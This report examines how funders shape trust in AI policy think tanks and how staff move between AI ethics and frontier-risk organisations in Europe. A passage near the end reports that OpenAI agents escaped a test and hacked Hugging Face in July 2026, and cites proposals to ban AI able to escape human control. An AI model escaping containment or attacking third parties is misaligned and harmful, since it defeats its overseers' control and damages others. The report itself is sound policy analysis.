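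Overall, analysts trusted academics most, then think tanks, then advocacy groups, and they especially doubted sources they considered ideological. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports the same pattern in three more provinces. According to Doberstein's *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016), 701 analysts took part across the four provinces. In UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), Doberstein complained that many officials were in effect "giving academics a free pass".

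If European officials think like Doberstein's analysts, an organisation that campaigns a lot loses some credibility as an adviser, whoever funds it. But the study varied the author, not the funder, and the analysts probably knew the Fraser Institute's politics well, whereas a Commission official may have no opinion about the KIRA Center. The minimum wage also divides left and right more clearly than AI safety does.

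The closest European experiment tested politicians rather than officials. Hanimann (2024), in *Experts*, showed 1,191 members of Swiss cantonal parliaments a newspaper quotation from an expert in favour of flu vaccination or bowel cancer screening, and randomly varied whether the expert worked at a university, in public administration or in the pharmaceutical industry. The politicians trusted the industry expert least and the other two about equally. An industry expert who gave only an opinion and pressed strongly for action scored about 4.6 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for an academic who cited evidence and pressed less.

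Prior agreement mattered more than any of this. Politicians who already agreed with the advice rated the expert at about 5.5, and those who disagreed at about 4.3. Only politicians who felt voters could hold them to account clearly marked down the industry expert. So a think tank's funder may become a problem for an MEP mainly when voters might hear about it, though Hanimann didn't test think tanks or NGOs.

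Low trust may not reduce influence. In *Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz surveyed about 300 Chilean politicians, who rated interest groups 4.3 out of 7 for credibility on average, compared with 5.5 for academic and government sources. The politicians then read short policy descriptions that differed only in the named source, and the descriptions attributed to interest groups were just as persuasive as the others. The response rate was only about 13 per cent, but the result is a good reason not to treat a credibility score as a measure of influence.

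### What happens when readers learn who paid

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how funding affects trust, using economists and 1,500 American adults. Respondents read about a finding, said how much they believed it, and then learned about the author's conflict of interest. One example was a study of a trading strategy whose author had received money from a company that used such strategies. Trust fell by 40 per cent if the money was a consulting fee and by 34 per cent if it was a research grant.

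The amount made little difference to trust, which fell by 37 per cent for a fee of $10,000 and by 44 per cent for one of $1 million. Who paid mattered more, since having been an expert witness for a private plaintiff reduced trust in an author by 28 per cent, but the same work for the US Department of Justice reduced it by only 15 per cent.

These percentages are approximate because the researchers converted verbal answers into numbers, counting "somewhat" less trust as a 20 per cent fall and "seriously" less as 50 per cent. The order of the results is more reliable than their size. None of the examples is quite like a grant from a foundation that has strong views on AI but no product to sell. The nearest is probably an author with a declared political allegiance, which reduced trust by 17 per cent on average.

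Like officials, doctors read evidence to make practical decisions, so they may be a better model for officials than the general public is, but studies of doctors disagree. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, found that hospital clinicians rated an invented antidepressant study about 31 per cent lower when its lead investigator had several conflicts of interest. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial with Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing industry funding made no measurable difference, even though the psychiatrists were generally critical of the industry. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners either. Officials who say funding matters to them may likewise read a paper no differently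 when they know who paid for it.

A researcher could test this directly and fairly cheaply by giving officials the same two-page brief on AI incidents and changing only the funder named on it. Some copies would name Coefficient Giving, some a German foundation, some Google, and some no funder. The AI Office's two enforcement units are too small for this test, so the researcher would need ministries in several countries to take part.

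### Talos and the single American donor

The most direct European testimony is in Talos's November 2025 appeal for donations. Talos had received most of its budget from Coefficient Giving. It wrote that government institutions and think tanks can be sensitive to who pays for their external fellows, and that regulations or internal rules can prevent them from accepting staff funded entirely by one American donor. It wanted €200,000 from other donors, enough to place ten junior fellows in European government institutions for six months each.

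Talos had an obvious interest here because the argument gave new donors a reason to contribute, though Talos expected existing donors to provide about 80 per cent of its budget. But it was fairly candid about the evidence, which it called "early". It listed the effect of funding sources among its uncertainties and said the source was not decisive for every role. It did not name any institution that had turned down a fellow or cite any rule that would require one to do so.

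Talos's account fits its list of named hosts, which includes no ministry or EU institution, though nationality rules and security vetting could also explain their absence. The UK evidence fits less well. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which has a large grant from the same donor, sends staff on secondment to DSIT. DSIT also accepted a secondee whose salary the Tony Blair Institute paid. The Commission may be stricter, but a large American grant evidently doesn't exclude an organisation from every ministry.

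It is also unclear whether officials would be objecting because the donor is American, because Talos depends on it, or because it has strong opinions about the subject the fellow will work on. The Future of Life Institute has since given Talos a grant, which slightly reduces Talos's dependence on that donor. But the institute is also American and campaigns on AI risk, so its grant doesn't address the other two objections.

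Being American can sometimes help when presenting research to officials. In *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, Hawkins reports a trial with more than 2,000 Peruvian government officials, who were much more interested in research evidence when American students offered it than when Peruvian students did. European officials who worry about dependence on American technology may react differently, particularly to American funding.

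The €200,000 is 8 per cent of Talos's projected budget. Earmarking it could satisfy a rule about who pays a particular fellow, but it would not reassure an official who distrusts the whole programme, because the old donor's money would still pay for most of the selection and training.

### The criticism since 2023

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and calculation. Some of its members prioritise preventing catastrophes that could affect all future generations, including those caused by AI. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are both associated with the movement. Since 2023, critics have accused such donors of steering governments' attention towards extreme risks.

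*Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up* (Tiratelli, 2023) made an early version of the charge in April 2023. Tiratelli, a sociologist who had donated according to the movement's principles since 2014, reported donations to the all-party group for future generations and to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). He also reported that a new organisation, Labour for the Long Term, had given £30,000 for a policy adviser to the Labour politician Wes Streeting.

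The evidence of influence was weaker. An unnamed Cabinet Office source told Tiratelli that research centres close to the movement had built a "revolving door" with the civil service, and CLTR was one of the examples. But CLTR's founders were civil servants before they received any of this money, so their careers don't show that donors put people into government. Labour for the Long Term replied that it did not align itself with effective altruism and that its donors, whom it didn't name, were all Labour supporters giving in a personal capacity.

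The criticism turned to AI before the Bletchley summit that autumn. The Citizens (2023), a campaigning journalism group, described the government's Frontier AI Taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and objected that several members were effective altruists. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported the same investigation more cautiously, saying that members' backgrounds suggested the Taskforce "may" make decisions that sideline the public. Those backgrounds are a reason to watch the Taskforce's decisions closely, but they aren't evidence that any decision was bad. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, Gill acknowledged criticism of the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus but thought the prime minister deserved credit for trying to lead.

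The most detailed investigation is *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published in October 2023. It is about the United States but also says that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Much of it covers the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which funds fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, much as Talos hopes to do in Europe. It also covers the think tanks RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Several critics feared that the network would lead to licences for developing advanced AI, which they thought would protect the largest companies.

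| Recipient | Documented by Politico | Inferred by critics | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million set aside in 2022 for the first fellows, some of whom went to senators working on AI laws | Fellows draw Congress away from present harms | Horizon has no policy goals, doesn't screen for beliefs about long-term risk and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices |
| RAND | Over $15 million in spring 2023 for AI and biosecurity | The money encourages RAND to support licensing | RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis |
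| CSET | $97 million in two grants | Congress hears the donor's concerns without knowing the source | CSET decides on its research and recommendations independently |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | A $30 million grant to OpenAI; Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | The donor's allies would gain from licensing | Such rules would burden the largest companies most; Moskovitz will give any profits to philanthropy |

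Politico reported some details that are awkward for the organisations. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity. In April 2023, the month of the first RAND grant, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to recipients he asked to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final. The email is good evidence that someone at RAND was advocating privately, but not that the donor had asked for this.

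Other details weaken the charge. A fellow in one senator's office worked mainly on biotechnology. Another, at the Senate Commerce Committee, worked largely on a law about computer chips and science, and the committee later hired that person full-time. This is the report's clearest case of a donor-funded placement leading to a government job, and the placement had little to do with extreme risks from AI.

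In November 2025 President Trump's adviser David Sacks made a similar accusation from the opposite side. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by donors linked to effective altruism. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few people. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the poll is very weak evidence of donors' influence. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and sees huge potential benefits in the technology.

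The 2023 critics feared that the money would help the leading AI companies, whereas Sacks, a venture capitalist, thinks it turns people against AI. Attacks on an NGO's credibility can themselves be a form of lobbying. *Merchants of Doubt*, an economic model, shows how industry may be able to prevent action just by raising the suspicion that an NGO is radical, when acting is costly for the policymaker. The criticism may still be right, but officials should check the critics' interests too.

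### Whether donors steer policy

A donor can steer policy through a think tank only if the donor influences its agenda, the staff adopt that agenda, and officials fail to correct for the donor's influence.

The best supported of these claims is that funders influence the agenda. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risk, so its money clearly affects which papers get written. Whether it also affects their conclusions is a separate question. Donors may also restrain the organisations they fund. In a discussion among effective altruists, *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA*, one commenter cited the campaigner Holly Elmore's claim that many of the movement's institutions avoid funding public advocacy for a pause in AI development because they could lose influence with AI companies.

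There is hardly any evidence that staff absorb their donors' views. People who already worry about AI apply to organisations that work on it, and donors pick organisations run by such people, so staff and donors would mostly agree even if grants changed nobody's mind. A survey of fellows' opinions before a placement and a year later, with rejected applicants for comparison, could show whether fellows arrived with their views or acquired them there. The difference matters for judging the training, but less for judging the advice, because a ministry that takes ten fellows with the same opinion gets the same advice wherever that opinion came from.

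Officials can correct for a source to some extent, as Doberstein's analysts did when they discounted think tanks heavily. But Cruz's politicians expressed distrust and were still persuaded. Officials also have a much harder time correcting for research that nobody funded. If five think tanks propose similar licensing schemes and nobody has the money to develop an alternative, an official who distrusts all five still has only one kind of scheme to consider.

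Industry funding does worse on the same test. A company chooses the agenda, has a financial stake in the answer and often controls the data. Barrios and colleagues also reviewed evidence of actual bias and found that medical studies with industry sponsors were on average 1.4 times as likely to report significant results in the sponsor's favour. The odds were only 1.3 times as high in randomised trials but 22.4 times as high in observational studies, where researchers have more freedom in their methods. Policy papers allow even more freedom. Companies can also hire officials. After Matt Clifford joined Anthropic, Darling pointed out that the company already had help from Rishi Sunak, who had set up the Frontier AI Taskforce as prime minister.

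Government money isn't neutral either. Barrios and colleagues cite one study finding that government-funded research reports larger economic benefits from public spending, and another finding that central banks' own researchers report larger effects from a major central bank policy. Foundations outside effective altruism have agendas too. The European AI & Society Fund wants to reclaim AI from a few corporations, an aim as definite as preventing catastrophe. An official who discounts CLTR's advice because of its donors should therefore also discount advice from that fund's grantees.

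The better objection to the money linked to effective altruism is that it is too concentrated. Weiss-Blatt calls Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor in the field. AlgorithmWatch, which disagrees with the movement about which AI risks matter most, complains in a position paper that the movement receives "outsized resources". The complaint is reasonable, even though AlgorithmWatch competes with the movement for attention and perhaps for grants. Several donors with different opinions would probably fund more disagreement than a single donor giving the same total.

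### What disclosure can repair

Disclosure mainly prevents unpleasant surprises about who funds an organisation. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* reports a survey about a research foundation that depended on money from the cigarette company Philip Morris International. Respondents who read only the foundation's description of itself trusted it more than other respondents trusted the company. Once they learned who paid for it, they still thought its scientists were competent but had less trust in their honesty and findings. Passing money through an intermediary can therefore make research look more independent than it is. Nobody has shown that The Future Society's or SaferAI's undisclosed donors are a problem, but officials can't rule it out.

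The Quincy Institute's *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector* recommends that think tanks publish their funding to pre-empt criticism. This is good advice, because a donor list on a website is much less newsworthy than one a journalist has uncovered. But disclosure won't convince everyone. *Independent agencies, credible policies* (2025) found that independence can make public agencies more credible but doesn't offset the effect of stakeholders' existing opinions, and the same is probably true of think tanks.

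Disclosure doesn't remove bias or pay for the missing research, and it can lead readers to discount honest work. A funder can do more by giving up control. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust fell by 52 per cent when a company that supplied data kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12 per cent when the company waived that right. A think tank could print a similar waiver next to the funder's name on each report, so that a busy official would see both.

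When a think tank's employee works inside a ministry as a secondee or fellow, their briefs carry the ministry's name, so the minister who reads them has no reason to apply the discount Doberstein found. Only the ministry can then tell readers who pays the author, but the UK government doesn't routinely publish details of its secondments.

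## Movement between AI ethics and frontier-risk organisations

Public biographies show very few people moving between AI ethics and frontier-risk organisations, even though both advise many of the same officials and need some of the same skills. Both think AI can do serious harm, but they disagree about which harms deserve money and officials' attention now.

### What the two sides disagree about

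AlgorithmWatch has set out the ethics side's objections in the most detail. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) says that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities across most tasks). It describes work on discrimination by algorithms, election misinformation, the conditions of workers who train AI and the spread of data centres.

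Frontier-risk organisations worry more about what happens if AI keeps improving quickly. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* recommends immediate action on AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure and on research to make openly released models safer. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a plan by economists, AI researchers and former politicians, warns of cyber and biological attacks carried out with AI, and of losing control over AI systems. It also predicts that most of the wealth from AI will end up outside Europe.

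The two sides also trust different evidence. AlgorithmWatch prefers documented cases. It studied language models during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, for example, and found that the models' safeguards did not effectively protect regional candidates. Loi and colleagues distrust surveys that ask experts when AGI will arrive, because the answers are personal judgements, unlike the observed frequencies of repeated coin tosses. They are right, but a government that waited for frequencies could never prepare for a disaster that hasn't happened before. Frontier-risk organisations therefore have to rely on forecasts and on tests of what models can do.

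Their remedies sometimes conflict directly. AlgorithmWatch develops ways to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights and investigates how data centres affect nearby communities. The 2026 strategy aims to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5 to 15 per cent by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*). Meeting that target would require a great many new data centres.

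AlgorithmWatch's main philosophical objection is to longtermism, the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. Multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people gives an expected harm that outweighs any present harm. Loi and colleagues conclude that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while such calculations dominate.

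This is a good objection to longtermism but a weaker one to Europe's frontier-risk organisations, whose public arguments mostly don't depend on concern for future generations. To take an invented example, a 1 per cent chance of an attack that kills a million people alive today amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. Cyber defence is also useful to people who have never thought about the distant future.

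Loi and colleagues also object to treating AGI as inevitable, because citizens then discuss how to adapt to it rather than whether they want it. The objection applies fairly well to the 2026 strategy, which focuses on how Europe can get guaranteed access to the best models, but not to ControlAI, which campaigns for binding limits on such systems because it thinks governments can still stop them.

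### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Ethics organisations would have good reason to keep their distance from frontier-risk organisations if talk of catastrophe distracted people from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. This is decent evidence that such talk doesn't distract individual readers. As the review points out, it doesn't show whether institutions get distracted, because a ministry's budget and a committee's time are limited in a way that a reader's capacity for worry may not be.

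*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another version of the charge, that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI and the hype then distracts from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the concern. It also questions whether more investment must reduce attention to harm. Both replies are reasonable, but they don't answer AlgorithmWatch's complaint about where research money goes.

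The two concerns can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. AlgorithmWatch describes a similar chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against a catastrophic threat. It complains that longtermists neglect this chain because it is hard to model. An analyst who accepted this reasoning could work on election misinformation for either kind of organisation.

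### Confirmed moves

The table below uses *Andrew Strait* (MIT Sloan Management Review), *Nuala Polo* (AI Data & Analytics Network), *Michael Birtwistle* (IAPP) and the contributor list of the 2026 strategy. Information on Cornelia Kutterer's career comes from the biography described earlier.

| Person | Earlier post | Later post | Did the subject change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelia Kutterer | Head of the legal department at BEUC, the European consumer organisation, then technology policy at Microsoft | Adviser to SaferAI | Yes, from consumer protection to the risks of advanced AI |
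| Andrew Strait | Ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind | Associate director, Ada Lovelace Institute | Partly, from one company's ethics work to the industry's practices in general |
| Nuala Polo | AI assurance lead, DSIT | UK public policy lead, Ada Lovelace Institute | Partly, from ways of checking AI systems to AI regulation in general |
| Michael Birtwistle | Head of regulatory work at the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Associate director for law and policy, Ada Lovelace Institute | Hardly |
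| Anton Leicht | KIRA Center | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Hardly, since Leicht still works on AI policy |

Only Kutterer went from an organisation concerned with people's rights to one concerned with frontier risk, and she spent years at Microsoft in between. Nobody in the table moved from a frontier-risk organisation to an ethics one. Strait comes closest, because he left a developer of frontier models for Ada, but he had already worked on ethics at the developer.

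The table also contains nobody who left an ethics organisation to work on frontier models in government. This is weak evidence that such moves are rare, because employers' staff biographies normally list previous jobs, so people who left Ada appear only on their next employer's pages, if at all.

The AI Security Institute has a Societal Impacts team that, according to one of its job adverts, studies "high-impact societal risks" from the use of frontier AI. AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy* describes a research unit there that evaluates frontier models and develops ways to reduce their effects on society. An Ada researcher who had studied how people use chatbots could join such a team without changing subject much. A specialist in discrimination would find less to do, because the government said when it renamed the institute in 2025 that the institute would not focus on bias.

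NGOs don't seem to be a major source of the institute's staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, although a one-sentence description could easily leave out a few NGO recruits. Sietzy, the unit's head, spent almost a decade at the consultancy McKinsey, partly on pandemic preparedness.

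A person's subject can also differ from their employer's label. Connor Dunlop led the Ada Lovelace Institute's European work and researched the governance of general-purpose models, from checks before release to monitoring afterwards, according to the OECD's profile *Connor Dunlop*. The institute lists reports on safety testing and post-deployment monitoring among Dunlop's work. Someone with this background could join the AI Office's safety unit and keep the same subject, while a colleague who studied AI in public services would have to learn a new one.

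### Who wrote the 2026 strategy

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* shows which organisations work together on a large project. Seven Research Leads led the drafting with help from Contributing Experts, and a Senior Expert Council of 14 reviewed the drafts and gave strategic advice. The table counts the Research Leads and council members by the employers the paper lists, and treats KIRA, GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI as frontier-risk organisations.

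| Employer | Senior Expert Council | Research Leads |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-risk organisations | 2 | 2 |
| AI ethics organisations | 0 | 0 |
| Universities | 7 | 2 |
| Other think tanks, research institutes and policy bodies | 2 | 3 |
| Former politicians | 2 | 0 |
| Companies | 1 | 0 |

These 21 people, except the one company representative, led on all questions of content. As Editorial Lead, Daniel Privitera of KIRA resolved disagreements and took final responsibility for the text. This gave KIRA, a small frontier-risk organisation in Berlin, more say than its two places out of 21 would have given it on their own. The count excludes the Contributing Experts, so ethics organisations may have taken part, but none had a leading role.

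*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* acknowledges that it leaves out several important and urgent questions, including military AI, the effects of AI on information, the environment, education and child safety, who gains from AI, and what a healthy democracy might look like once AI has transformed society. Any plan has to leave some subjects out, and an ethics organisation's report on welfare software would normally omit biological weapons. Still, ethics organisations work on most of the subjects the strategy omits, so a member of their staff would have had relatively little to draft.

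### Shared hosts and committees

Junior staff are more likely to cross between the camps through a fellowship. The 13 hosts that Talos Network names include SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, but also the Ada Lovelace Institute, the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. A fellow whom Talos selected and trained for work on advanced AI can therefore spend six months at an organisation mainly concerned with fairness or corporate power.

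Talos also says that many hosts have taken fellows in every round since 2022 and regard the programme as their best source of full-time staff, but it doesn't say whether Ada is one of them. AlgorithmWatch and EDRi are not among the named hosts, so the overlap mostly involves think tanks that already do some frontier work.

More senior people meet on committees. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, has given Ada and The Future Society seats on its European committee, according to its *European Steering Committee*. Partnership on AI also announced Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, as a member. The committee includes people from Amazon, OpenAI and JPMorganChase too, so shared membership doesn't make the NGOs allies. The standards committee JTC 21 is probably better evidence of cooperation, because SaferAI and equality groups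 there have to agree on the wording of the same documents.

### Skills and obstacles

An Ada Lovelace Institute advert for an associate director puts audits, impact assessments and model evaluations in one research programme. These methods have a lot in common. An analyst at an ethics organisation who examines a city's software for detecting welfare fraud might work out who could be wrongly accused, compare error rates across groups and decide what the city must fix before using the software. Someone who tests whether a language model can help with a cyberattack also has to define a harm, design a test and decide which result would be unacceptable.

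Specialist knowledge transfers less well. The cyber evaluator would have to learn discrimination law, and the welfare analyst would have to learn how to get the best performance out of a model, because a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

The two fields can misunderstand each other even over a familiar word like "risk". Many frontier-risk specialists would weigh a risk against the benefits, but Loi and colleagues object that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. If software wrongly accuses 20 people of fraud but speeds up payments to 2,000 others, a person trained to add up harms and benefits might approve it, while a rights lawyer might not. An applicant who used the wrong kind of argument in an interview could seem careless about rights to an AI ethics organisation, or about numbers to a frontier-risk one.

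Personal networks are harder to observe, but the method used in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) would also suit think tanks. The paper links researchers who have co-written papers, then measures the share of links that stay within safety or ethics and how many of the shortest routes between the two fields pass through a few well-connected people. If the same analysis of European reports and committees found that nearly every route passed through a few directors, junior staff in one field would have little chance of hearing about a job in the other.

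Distrust may matter most for people who want to join AlgorithmWatch. In a paper, AlgorithmWatch objects to an "encroachment" of effective altruist "ideas, personnel, and money" into politics and philanthropy, so an applicant from an organisation with effective altruist donors might have to explain that history before discussing their skills. In the opposite direction, someone who thinks AGI is mainly a marketing idea could answer The Future Society's application question about an agency to prohibit unsafe AI training, but might not want to work there.

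Ethics organisations can also distrust the government bodies that frontier-risk staff want to join. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the American research group AI Now Institute interpreted UK AISI's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI. It warned that using frontier models for such work carries its own significant risks. For staff who share this view, working at UK AISI could mean helping to legitimise a use of AI they oppose.

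### Whether 2026 brought them closer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which gave AI ethics and frontier-risk organisations a common example. The incident involved a loss of control, but it was also an ordinary case of a company's product harming somebody else, which raised questions about who was responsible and whom the company had to tell. AlgorithmWatch's demand for accountability and SaferAI's demand for better risk management both apply to it.

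Some institutions have since combined the two vocabularies. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's human rights committee proposed banning very powerful AI systems that could escape human control. The same month the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called the AI race a human rights emergency, according to EUalive's *UN rights chief* (2026). In November the European Commission's ethics advisers published *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, advice whose subtitle includes "safety, security and human agency".

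But the incidents can't explain all of this, because some cooperation came earlier. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, dates from March. Its supporters include ControlAI, PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute, the digital rights group Center for AI and Digital Policy, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Most of the supporters are American, so the declaration is weak evidence about relations between NGOs in Brussels or Berlin. Signing a declaration also takes much less agreement than sharing staff or a budget.

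There is also evidence that the two kinds of organisation remain distant. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face hack, CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026) described the debate over AI risks as becoming divisive. The strategy that left out most of the ethics organisations' subjects appeared the same month. Ada had also kept working on its old subject rather than abandoning it for frontier risk. In May it had published a report on measuring whether the oversight of AI in public services works, which Horton (2026) describes in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*.

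The staggered enforcement of the AI Act may be keeping the two camps apart for now. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, which gives frontier-risk staff a regulator to advise and perhaps join. The rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software matter more to ethics organisations, but the AI omnibus delayed them, and groups such as Access Now spent part of the year trying to stop legislators from weakening them. Ada is a partial exception because it has a grant for work with EU institutions, including the AI Office. Once the delayed rules apply, regulators will need more people who understand discrimination and public services, and staff from the two camps may work together in government more often than they now take jobs in each other's organisations.
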